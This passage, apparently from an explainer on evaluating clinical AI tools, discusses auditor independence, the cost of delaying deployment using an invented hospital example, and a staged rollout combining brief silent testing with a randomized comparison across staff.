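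An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to find too many faults. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or customers could pay for them jointly. Konrad and colleagues suggest using several evaluators, publishing the criteria in advance, and reporting disagreements rather than averaging them. These measures would help, but an independent auditor can still miss faults, as the Nimrod adviser did while working for the ministry rather than the company that wrote the safety case. Publishing the test data where privacy allows, or at least the full counts of errors, lets people with no stake in the contract repeat the accuracy calculation.

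Delay can also harm people. In an invented example, 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients each month have a dangerous condition, and staff catch 12 of them in time. The hospital doesn't know beforehand whether a new tool will improve on this. If the tool would raise the number to 16, a year-long silent trial would leave 48 more patients without a timely diagnosis than launching it at once. If staff instead came to rely on the tool and caught only 10, launching it at once would lead to 24 fewer timely diagnoses a year.

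A hospital can take a middle course between a year of silent testing and an immediate launch. The worst faults show up quickly, as when the Toronto model flagged every kidney, so a few weeks of silent testing can rule many of them out. The hospital can then give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff, as the Swedish trial did with patients, and compare the results. This lets some patients benefit sooner if the tool works, without putting all of them at risk if it doesn't.
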